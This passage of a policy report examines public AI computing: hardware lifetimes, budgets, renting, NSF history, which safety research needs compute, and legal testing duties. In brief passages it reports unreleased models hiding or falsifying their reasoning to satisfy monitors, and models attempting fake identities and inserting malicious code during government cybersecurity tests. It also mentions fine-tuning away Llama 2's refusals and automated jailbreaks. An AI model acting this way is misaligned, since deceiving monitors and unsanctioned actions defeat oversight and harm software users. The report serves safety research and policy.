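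Companies depreciate this hardware over five or six years. Fortune (2026) quotes an analysis that contrasts this with steel mills and railway tracks, which lasted 40 to 45 years. Some critics think even five years is too long. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years because of rapid obsolescence and physical wear. The replacement rates at Illinois cast doubt on the claim about wear. Old chips also still have customers. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has signed contracts for 2020-model chips that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, as the National Law Review notes.

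Five or six years seems a reasonable planned lifetime for a public research machine. Well before then, its chips will be too old to train leading models, but researchers can still do a lot with them. Unfortunately, this also makes the machine's replacement easy to postpone. If a minister delays it by two years, the old machine will keep running and few people outside the field will notice.

### Paying for the same machine six times

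The yearly cost of replacing hardware is its purchase price divided by its useful life. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million, according to Pilz and colleagues. Replacing a machine like that costs $75 million a year if it lasts eight years, $120 million if it lasts five, and $154 million if it lasts 3.9. Electricity and staff cost extra.

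If each machine lasts five years, a 30-year programme needs six, which would cost $3.6 billion at El Capitan's price. After the first purchase, the government would have to approve five replacements. If each had a 90% chance of approval, independent of the others, the chance of getting all five would be 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. Renewals are probably not independent, because a programme that has won two of them has users and a reputation to support its case for the next. But unlike a collider, which needs one very large decision followed by running costs, a computing programme needs a large decision in almost every parliament.

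### How fast a flat budget falls behind

In March 2025, El Capitan was the largest known public AI supercomputer and had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest company machine. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed a successor, Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that El Capitan was still the top American machine in the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at high-precision scientific arithmetic. But it had only about 3% of the computing power of the largest AI site, which was 7.5 times as powerful as Colossus had been 20 months earlier.

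Suppose the leading machines grow by a factor of *g* each year, a dollar buys *p* times as much computing as it did the year before, and the public budget grows by a factor of *b*. The size of a newly bought public machine relative to the leaders then changes by a factor of *bp*/*g* each year.

With a flat budget (*b* = 1), *p* = 1.3 and *g* = 2.5, the yearly factor is 1.3/2.5 = 0.52, so the public machine loses almost half its relative size every year. After five years it has 0.52^5, or 3.8%, of its initial relative size. A machine that began a tenth as large as the leader's would then be about 1/260 as large.

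These values match the 2019–25 data from Pilz and colleagues, in which the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI's newer figures are higher for both *p* and *g*. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (a factor of 3.3 a year). The table shows how much the result depends on which figures are used.

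| Growth of the leaders (*g*) | Performance per dollar (*p*) | Relative size left after five years, flat budget | Yearly budget growth needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (leading machines, 2019–25) | 1.3 | 3.8% | 92% |
| 3.3 (largest site, 2024–26) | 1.49 | 1.9% | 121% |
| 2.5 (new AI chips sold worldwide) | 1.49 | 7.5% | 68% |
| 2.2 (largest planned site, to January 2028) | 1.49 | 14% | 48% |

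The last row compares Colossus 2 with Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. The row's figure would be too optimistic if someone built a larger site that hasn't been announced yet. Epoch AI's 90% range for *p* is 36% to 66% a year, which would put the second row's 1.9% anywhere between 1.2% and 3.2%.

Staying near the front would be expensive for a government even in the mildest case, where costs grow 48% a year. Britain would have to replace its £750 million machine with one costing about £5 billion five years later. At 121% growth, the replacement would cost about £40 billion.

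Chip prices matter less than they appear to in the formula, because companies benefit from cheaper chips too, so a rise in *p* usually raises *g* as well. If everyone pays the same prices, *p* cancels out, and the public machine's relative size depends only on whether the public budget grows as fast as the companies' spending. Leading hardware costs are growing 1.9-fold a year, so a machine on a flat budget keeps 1/1.9, or 53%, of its relative size each year, close to the 52% above. In practice, some companies pay less. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's own chips at cost bought about 2.5 times as much theoretical performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300.

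However, these growth rates cannot continue for 30 years. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it doubled every year for five years, it would reach roughly 45% of today's GDP, which is implausible. Company spending has to slow down, and when it does, a flat public budget will stop falling further behind, though the public share may be very small by then.

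The public share of AI computing capacity fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025 in Pilz and colleagues' data. Governments were spending more during those years, but Epoch AI reports that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Governments have since become keener. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, though many of them may be small or never open.

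### Public sums beside company spending

Fortune reported in October 2026, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion. In 2024 the four largest buyers spent about $230 billion, according to Zeoli.

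The table lists some public projects alongside that total. One is a $1 billion deal between the US Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD for two machines (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

| Public project | Sum | Time the four companies would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's operations centre, per year | $7 million | 5 minutes |
| Two AMD machines for the Department of Energy | $1 billion | 12 hours |
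| Britain's new AIRR machine | £750 million (about $1 billion) | 12 hours |
| EU gigafactories, mostly uncommitted | €10 billion (about $11.4 billion) | 6 days |

This comparison is rough and exaggerates the gap. The companies' figures cover hundreds of sites and include land, offices, ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, delivery warehouses. Much of the AI hardware is used to serve customers rather than for research, and a government laboratory does not have to serve hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The periods also differ, because most of the public sums cover several years. Even so, no plausible correction for these differences would raise the 12 hours to a year.

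There is a similar gap between public and private spending on AI as a whole. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

### Promising a fixed amount of computing

A government could promise researchers a fixed capacity, such as the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, instead of trying to keep pace with the companies. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the chips for a replacement five years later would cost about a seventh as much. This would suit safety work that does not need the largest machines. The fixed capacity would become less useful over time, though, because researchers want to study new models, which keep getting bigger. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold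 a year since 2020.

One compromise is to keep the budget flat. After five years, the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing, though the project would still fall behind the companies.

A fixed target is riskiest for a university or agency that buys one machine at a time with a special capital grant, as Bristol did for Isambard-AI. No regular budget pays for a replacement when the machine gets old, so the institution has to win a new grant from ministers who may never have heard of the first. The falling price makes the new grant easier to ask for, but it also makes the project less impressive to announce.

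### Renting

Governments can also rent chips from cloud companies, as the EU plans to do with its gigafactories. Renting avoids construction, and a new contract can specify newer chips.

It usually costs more if researchers keep the chips busy. Zeoli puts the price of an H100 bought in 2023, with its share of the server, network and storage, at $40,000, plus about $0.40 an hour for power and space. At 70% use, owning it for five years works out at $1.70 for each hour of use. If it has to go after three years, the figure is $2.57. One-year rental contracts for the same chip cost $1.70 an hour at their lowest, in October 2025, and $2.35 the following March. Owning therefore matched the cheapest rent of the period and was well below the later price. (The calculation leaves out support staff and interest, so the true advantage is smaller.)

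That increase happened in five months. A programme with $10 million would have got 5.9 million chip-hours in October and 4.3 million in March, 28% less, even if no parliament had voted to cut its budget. Prices can also fall quickly, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut. But a public programme cannot easily save its money until prices fall, especially if it has to spend each year's budget within the year.

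Renting is riskiest for agencies that depend on yearly appropriations and for researchers with short grants, because they have no old machine to fall back on when the contract ends. An owner whose budget disappears can often find enough money for electricity to keep ageing chips running for a year or two. Long contracts reduce this risk, but they also commit the government to chips that will be out of date before the contracts end.

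### Buying a fifth of the machine every year

A rolling programme replaces part of its hardware each year. If the hardware lasts five years, the programme buys a fifth of the budgeted hardware annually and retires the oldest fifth. This replaces a large funding request every five years with a smaller, similar request every year.

The main advantage of a rolling programme is that skipping one year's purchase does less damage. Suppose performance per dollar rises by 49% a year and the government skips a purchase but keeps the old chips running. A rolling programme would have 67% of the capacity it had planned for that year, while one that replaces everything at once would have 14%. But the rolling programme has to win funding for new chips every year, whereas the other has to do so only when a replacement is due.

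Rolling purchases also reduce the risk of buying at the wrong moment, because chips improve in jumps. Price-performance was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, but chips bought in 2025 were on average 91% better value than those bought in 2024. A government that had spent its whole five-year budget in early 2024 would have missed that improvement.

In the United States, a rolling programme might also do better under stopgap budgets. If Congress has funded yearly replacements steadily, they should be easier to present as a continuing activity than a whole new supercomputer.

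A rolling programme has a serious technical drawback for large training runs, because its chips are split into five smaller groups of different ages. An experiment that would fit on Isambard-AI might not fit on any single group. A government could get larger groups by buying every two or three years instead, but the bills would be bigger.

Rolling purchases leave agencies with steady budgets exposed to gradual cuts by a finance ministry. If the ministry cuts the annual purchase by 10% every year, nothing closes and supporters have no dramatic vote to organise around, but after five years the annual purchase is 41% smaller.

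### What NSF has kept going since 1985

NSF has been replacing supercomputers this way for about 40 years, though it staggers the replacements across universities rather than within one building. In 1985 it chose centres at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton and San Diego, and it soon added Pittsburgh. It has paid for national machines at universities ever since, under seven presidents and several programme names. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider in 1993, four of the five centres were still in the programme.

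The individual hosts were much less secure. NSF stopped funding Princeton's centre after about five years, by which time its supplier had left the supercomputer business. In 1997 NSF reorganised the programme around Illinois and San Diego, and Cornell and Pittsburgh lost their leading roles. Pittsburgh returned in 2000 by winning $45 million for a new machine, which was the second fastest in the world by November 2001. Cornell never regained its place. Texas, which was not an original centre, later became one of the most important, and its Frontera machine ranked fifth in the world in 2019.

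This arrangement probably helped the programme survive. NSF could drop a weak host or a failed supplier without ending the programme, and no single machine was expensive enough to attract the attention that the Super Collider did. Universities that lost one competition could keep some of their staff and compete again.

But NSF's record comes from a time when it was much easier to keep up. Frontera cost $60 million, slightly less after inflation than Pittsburgh's machine nearly two decades earlier. (Blue Waters, an Illinois machine that NSF funded in between, cost over $200 million.) Frontera and the Pittsburgh machine could both reach the world's top five on similar budgets because most of the other large machines belonged to governments, whose budgets, as Pilz and colleagues note, also rose slowly. In the formula's terms, the leaders' spending was growing not much faster than NSF's, until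 AI companies made it grow much faster. The replacement rates from Illinois covered 1,056 AI chips, while Colossus 2 has the power of 1.5 million.

Supercomputer owners may now be replacing their machines less often. The November 2026 TOP500 had 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua. At that pace, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. Since companies often leave their AI machines off the list, it is better evidence about traditional supercomputing than about AI.

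NSF can also use each competition to decide what the next machine is for. Its centres have lasted by serving whichever sciences needed them, from astrophysics to genetics, and no field has had a permanent claim on the hardware. Safety researchers who got time on one machine would have to make their case again when NSF chose the next one.

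## What safety research and evaluation can do with public compute

How much safety researchers would lose without access to a new machine depends on what they study. Some need little more than an internet connection and a company's permission, while others need hundreds of chips at once.

### Testing closed models from outside

Evaluators use a closed model through the developer's interface, so the computing runs on the developer's chips. Suppose an evaluator runs fifty hacking tasks twenty times each, and each attempt uses a million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the runs would cost $10,000. Designing the tasks, building a safe practice network and checking the results would probably cost much more, because they take skilled people's time.

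Grants from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, give an idea of safety research budgets. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. Some of this work should not need a supercomputer. For example, a University of Illinois team is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, is building monitors that look for scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) without seeing inside the model.

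Public programmes can help by paying for access to commercial models. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) lists credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models among the resources that NAIRR offers. But the companies decide what they give and to whom. According to NSF, Anthropic's contribution to the pilot was access for ten researchers working on climate change.

### Looking inside open-weight models

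With an open-weight model, researchers can read and change the numbers inside it while it processes text. They might compare those numbers when the model tells the truth and when it lies, then change them to see if the lying stops. Each test can take less than a second, but the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least eleven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few university groups have that many, and most studies of this kind use small models because of computing limits, according to *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract.

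Studies of smaller models can be cheap, and for such work skilled researchers are harder to find than chips. A University of Utah project got 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test how well compressed language models work. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, until it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions.

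### Training models to misbehave

Some questions can only be answered by training a new model. Language models sometimes memorise private or copyrighted text and repeat it, but outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The models memorised a passage better when it made up a larger share of the training text, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

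The eight main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations for all eight. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, that is about 45,000 chip-hours. Renting the chips at October 2025 and March 2026 prices would cost $77,000 to $107,000, excluding failed runs. Most academic budgets can't cover that, but a public machine can easily supply the chip-hours, and NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* says NAIRR made the project possible.

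It is harder to tell whether such results hold for much larger models. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, wrote software for training very large models on public supercomputers and used it to study memorisation. They found that sufficiently large models can memorise a text after training on it once, and tested a way to prevent this. They also retrained a 405-billion-parameter model on Frontier, a US Department of Energy supercomputer.

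Retraining a model that size on 100 million tokens takes about 170 H100-hours, or less than $500 at those rental prices. But a common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store each parameter along with the data used to update it. That comes to 6.5 terabytes, so at least 81 H100s have to work together. A programme that offers plenty of hours but only a few chips at a time cannot support this experiment.

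Training models of that size from scratch also takes many GPU-hours. The table includes a hypothetical pair of Hubble-style models, each with 405 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Utah's hours are assumed to have been on A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s.

| Work | Example | H100-hours | Time using all of Isambard-AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | Fifty tasks, twenty attempts each | None | None | Model access, then staff |
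| Studying an open-weight model | Utah's compression project | 6,300 | About 1 hour | Staff, and memory for large models |
| Training small models | Hubble's eight main models | 45,000 | 8 hours | Compute |
| Repeating results at larger scale | Two models with 405 billion parameters | 1.7 million | 13 days | Compute, in one large block |

Public compute is therefore most valuable for training experiments, which are only part of what safety researchers want to do. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research by importance and by how easy it would be to make progress. The top area was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, which requires models of many sizes. The next three were tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, tests for deception, and ways to monitor AI agents, which all depend more on access to capable models than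 on training. The ranking is shaky, since only three people rated the importance of the top area.

### Models that outsiders cannot get

A public machine does not give researchers a company's closed weights or any access to its unreleased models. This lack of access has become a more serious problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or give false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

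Safety researchers would learn a lot from a model that does this. But people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and outsiders might then never test them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason to let independent evaluators test internal models too.

Companies already use models that outsiders cannot try. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders may also get only partial access. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model, it said it would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets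 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute could discover them because it had access to the models and staff who knew what to look for, neither of which a bigger supercomputer could have replaced.

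A company could copy its model's weights to a public machine, but it would worry about theft, particularly from a machine with thousands of users. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes instead that the owner keep the model on its own servers and that outside researchers send the owner experiments to run. They could then study the inner workings of a closed model without having a copy. Companies might still refuse, since detailed measurements of a model could help rivals imitate it. Even if they agreed, the experiments would run on the companies' own chips, so public compute would contribute little.

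### What open-weight models can stand in for

The strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best public closed models, and further behind unreleased ones. This gap often matters little for developing methods. In a study supported by the Center for AI Safety's cluster, researchers developed automatic ways to get past the safeguards of open-weight models. Many of these attacks also worked on closed models, including GPT-4, which was then a leading model. Open-weight models are similarly useful for developing ways to find hidden triggers, remove dangerous knowledge or detect lies.

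Open-weight models are much less useful for finding out what a particular closed model will do. Two models with similar test scores may behave very differently if their developers trained them differently. A closed model might learn to hide its reasoning because of the rewards it received in training, and an open-weight model might not. Researchers can train an open-weight model to hide its reasoning and then test detectors on it, but a detector that catches this planted behaviour might miss the same behaviour when it arises by accident.

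Researchers who wait for open-weight models to catch up cannot study an ability until months after it appears in closed models, by which time companies may have moved on to something more dangerous. That delay is acceptable for slow, basic research into how models work, but waiting is no help in deciding whether a company should release a model next week.

### How many public projects concern safety

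Under its rules, the NAIRR Pilot will publish the title and abstract of every project it supports, so a complete count should be possible. The rough estimate below uses the projects that the programme has chosen to publicise. It counts a project as safety research or evaluation if, according to its title or description, the project studies how AI systems fail, leak data, respond to attacks or work internally. It excludes tests of ordinary abilities and projects that use AI for some other purpose.

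NSF highlighted five projects in its two-year review, two of which count as safety research. One investigates whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, and the other is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for studying the inner workings of models. A third project, on whether AI can untie knots in a simulation, does not count because it tests an ordinary ability. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) highlighted four projects, one of which studies how to remove hidden triggers from models. In spring 2026, NAIRR's home page featured 12 projects on subjects such as water, farming and nuclear energy. None of them counts as safety research, but Hubble, which appeared in a news item on the same page, does.

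Two projects appear in more than one place, so there are 20 distinct projects. Four of them count, or 20%. Including Utah's compression project, which also looks at robustness, raises the share to 25%. The 20 are not a random sample, because NSF picked projects that make good publicity. Even if they were, the true share could be anywhere between about 6% and 44%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* has a better sample, though from a different programme. It examined randomly selected grants from NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022 and estimated that 10–15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness. NAIRR supports much more applied science than a computing directorate, so a reasonable guess is that about a tenth of its projects, or about 60 of the first 600, concern safety in this broad sense. Far fewer would deal with loss of control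 or other dangers from the most advanced systems.

Comparing NAIRR with AIRR or EuroHPC would require counting chip-hours as well as projects. The UK AI Security Institute uses AIRR, and one large government user can use more of a machine than dozens of small university projects. Even on NAIRR, seven safety projects with 20,000 hours each would together use slightly less time than one project the size of Hubble, which would have needed about 144,000 hours on A100s.

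### Two ways to share the hardware

NDIF started with a $9 million NSF grant, according to Northeastern University, which runs it. It is meant to let many researchers study the same large model without each needing enough chips to load it.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets researchers share a model running on a remote server. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which of the model's internal numbers to read or change. The software converts the program into a list of operations and sends it to the server, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the model, makes the changes during the run and returns the results. A task may take a fraction of a second, after which the server can start the next person's task. On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher would have to reserve a group of chips,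 load hundreds of gigabytes and leave the chips idle while deciding what to try next.

The saving is large. NDIF runs on only 32 chips: eight powerful H200s and 24 older A40s. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 among the available models. The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of that model but not two. Antypas said the aim was to study models with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one of those would need nearly twice the H200s' memory.

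Anyone can use the software on their own hardware. The shared service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The service suits quick experiments on existing models, but people who want to train a model for a week still need their own block of chips.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers such blocks. Its cluster has 256 A100s and a team to help users. Running all year, the chips would provide 2.2 million hours. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, from an NSF programme that shares out supercomputer time, says two Illinois supercomputers, Delta and DeltaAI, provide 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year for NAIRR. So one charity can run a safety cluster almost as large as an important part of the national programme. (In total computing power, though, it is equivalent to only about 80 H100s,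 or 1.5% of Isambard-AI.)

The cluster has supported dozens of papers, on subjects including lie detection, ethical behaviour and the removal of unwanted knowledge. It also supported work on detecting Android malware, so even a machine for safety research needs someone to decide which projects qualify. The cluster's main weakness is limited access. In 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they already had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

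### Is compute really the bottleneck?

Some funders have money but not enough people to evaluate applications. *Grantmaking*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a $12 million programme that for this reason considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts. Salaries also make up much of the cost of research. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, Hubble's compute would have cost about half as much as one researcher for a year, and the Hubble paper has ten authors.

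Some good projects also seem to go unfunded. The AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. Some of the rejected proposals were probably weak, but it seems unlikely that all of them were. In a survey cited in Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), 51% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 45% named resources or budgets. The survey covered organisations putting responsible AI into practice, so it is only weak evidence about research laboratories.

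Both sides are partly right, because the scarce resource varies with the type of work. Another thousand chips would not help an evaluator who cannot get access to a model, but a hundred might make a large difference to a team that trains its own. Funding compute can also bring in people, since students who want to work on large models will go where those models are, and a public centre can hire staff as well as buy hardware. In June 2025 NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center extra money to assign an AI expert to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. Such an expert may help many safety teams more than a larger allocation would.

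Companies and philanthropists already provide a lot of what safety researchers need, but this support can disappear at short notice. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The organisation that managed the AI Safety Fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took over the fund. Company support also gives donors some influence over research on their own products. Public money can come as grants instead of chips, and grants can pay for staff or rented compute as each project requires. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

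Public compute could also make AI more dangerous by helping people build stronger systems. NAIRR is meant to help them do so, since one of its goals is to accelerate AI. The software that Singh and colleagues wrote to study memorisation also helps people train large models for other purposes.

At NAIRR's present size, the direct effect is probably small. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines in the early pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, or a third of one percent of Colossus 2. NAIRR got so little of their time that, at full speed, they could have done all the computing it allocated in about ten days. A bigger concern is that a public laboratory could develop a more efficient training method, which could make every company's hardware more productive. The objection is much stronger against a "CERN for AI" that trained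 its own leading models than against giving researchers computing time to study existing ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that a general science programme will tend to favour other sciences over safety research. NAIRR's first call for projects, in 2024, was for work on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. But the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) shows that the winners included studies of permafrost, farm pests and medical images as well as language-model safety. By June 2026 the programme had six focus areas, one of which combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, according to slides from the University of Utah.

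This broadening probably helped NAIRR survive a change of president, and the crop scientists and doctors who use it may defend it in future. Safety researchers benefit from these allies but compete with them for computing time. Rules that reserve some of that time for safety research could protect their share, as long as someone enforces them.

### What steady access would add

NAIRR's 2024 rules expected projects to finish within six months. A later version allows twelve, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. That is long enough for a single experiment like Hubble, but too short to follow how AI systems change from one generation to the next.

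An evaluator who wanted to know whether models were becoming more deceptive could run the same test on each new model for a few years, until the test became too easy or models learned to recognise it. The evaluator would then need a harder test, and would have to run both tests on some of the same models to compare the new scores with the old ones. An evaluator with access to ten years of models could run the new test on all of them and see how the trend had changed, whereas on a one-year grant the series would probably end with the first test.

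Storing open-weight models is cheap. When NSF expanded Delta and DeltaAI for NAIRR, it bought 1.5 petabytes of fast storage, enough for about 1,850 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model. Running the models decades later is harder, because software written for today's chips may not work on their successors. Someone would have to keep adapting the software or maintain a few old machines. An archive should also include copies saved partway through training, because researchers can use them to find when a behaviour first appeared.

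Old models would become more useful as methods improved. If researchers invented a reliable test for hidden triggers in 2035, they could check models from 2026 that companies and governments had built into their systems. After a serious accident, investigators could find out whether earlier versions of the model had shown warning signs that nobody noticed.

Steady funding would also keep the people who understand the tests. Small details, such as how many attempts a model gets or which tools it can use, can change a score. If the person who chose them leaves when a grant ends, the next team may not be able to tell whether a different score comes from a change in the model or in the test. The short updates and final report that NAIRR requires from each project will not record all of these details. A permanent centre could keep the code, the full transcripts and the failed experiments that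 researchers rarely publish.

Closed models would leave the largest gap in such an archive. An evaluator can keep all of a model's past outputs, but cannot test it on new questions after the company withdraws it. Public storage would help only if companies agreed to deposit their old models or the law required them to.

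## Legal duties, reserved shares and independent evaluators

A rule requiring companies to deposit their old models would not protect safety researchers' computing time or the public bodies that test new models. American science policy has tried three protections that might help. The nuclear weapons laboratories have a legal duty that they can hardly meet without supercomputers. The Human Genome Project reserved part of its budget for ethics and law. Congress funded its own independent adviser on technology until 1995.

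### Checking nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Before then, weapons designers who doubted that a warhead would work could explode one underground in Nevada. Warheads change with age because explosives degrade, metals corrode, and tritium, a gas that strengthens the explosion, decays by half about every 12 years. Without tests, designers needed another way to find out whether aging warheads would still work.

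The programme that followed is called stockpile stewardship. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how the three weapons laboratories replaced test explosions with simulations that they check against experiments. Each year, technicians take some warheads apart and measure what has changed, and scientists put the changes into a computer model of the weapon. They can trust the model to the extent that it reproduces the results of past nuclear tests and of new, smaller experiments. Some of the new experiments use plutonium but stop short of a nuclear explosion.

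In 1995 President Clinton started requiring a yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile, and in 2002 Congress put the requirement into law. The laboratory directors must assess each type of warhead and say whether the country needs a nuclear test to settle any doubts. Red teams of experts challenge the findings. The results go to the secretaries of energy and defence, then to the president and then to Congress.

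The law requires an assessment but lets the laboratories decide how to make it. In practice, they would struggle to do it without simulation. A politician who cuts the supercomputers risks a director reporting that the country needs to test again, and few research programmes can point to such an unwelcome consequence of losing their funding.

The computing programme has bought one leading machine after another since the mid-1990s. U.S. Department of Energy (2023) covers its first 25 years, including the Roadrunner, Trinity and Sierra supercomputers. El Capitan, America's most powerful public machine, belongs to the same series and so exists mainly for nuclear weapons. Congress also required a plan to bring exascale computing into stockpile stewardship in a defence act of December 2013 (reproduced by Justia), more than ten years before El Capitan was ready.

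The programme's budget was roughly $700 million in 2005, fell below $600 million by the end of the decade, and recovered to about $790 million by 2023. After inflation, the 2023 budget was about a quarter smaller than the 2005 one. The duty kept the programme going for three decades but did not stop Congress from cutting its funding. Computing also benefits from being a small part of a very large account. The agency that runs the weapons programme requested $30.0 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $790 million is less than 3% of that.

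Civilian scientists also benefited, because the weapons laboratories bought some of their machines jointly with the Department of Energy's science laboratories, which spread the cost of developing new designs. El Capitan came from the same joint purchase as Frontier, which Singh and colleagues used.

Critics have questioned whether the country needs all this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* pointed out that the Department of Energy was proposing a new, simpler warhead with wide safety margins, which could make the programme's large experiments and supercomputers unnecessary. Congress refused to fund that warhead, and the programme continued to acquire supercomputers. Opponents of nuclear weapons also object that a computer model good enough to check an old warhead can help design a new one.

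The first criticism is more relevant to AI. The laboratories that judge how much uncertainty is acceptable also receive the money for reducing it, and they can always ask for a more detailed simulation. A body with a legal duty to test AI models could make the same kind of request every year, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much testing was enough.

### Who has a duty to test AI models

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the company's own information is insufficient or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Office can demand access through the company's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies, including for refusing access,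 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers address access to closed models, a problem that public compute cannot solve. But the Office may evaluate models and does not have to. Companies with the most powerful models must test them themselves, and the Office could spend a year reading their reports without running any tests of its own. A finance ministry would therefore find the Office's computing budget much easier to cut than that of the weapons laboratories, whose reports are due every year.

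In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt to AI development but called for US legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under his proposal, every frontier model would have to pass tests for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

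The bill would be unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction led to and may work with Democrats. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

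### How much computing mandatory tests would need

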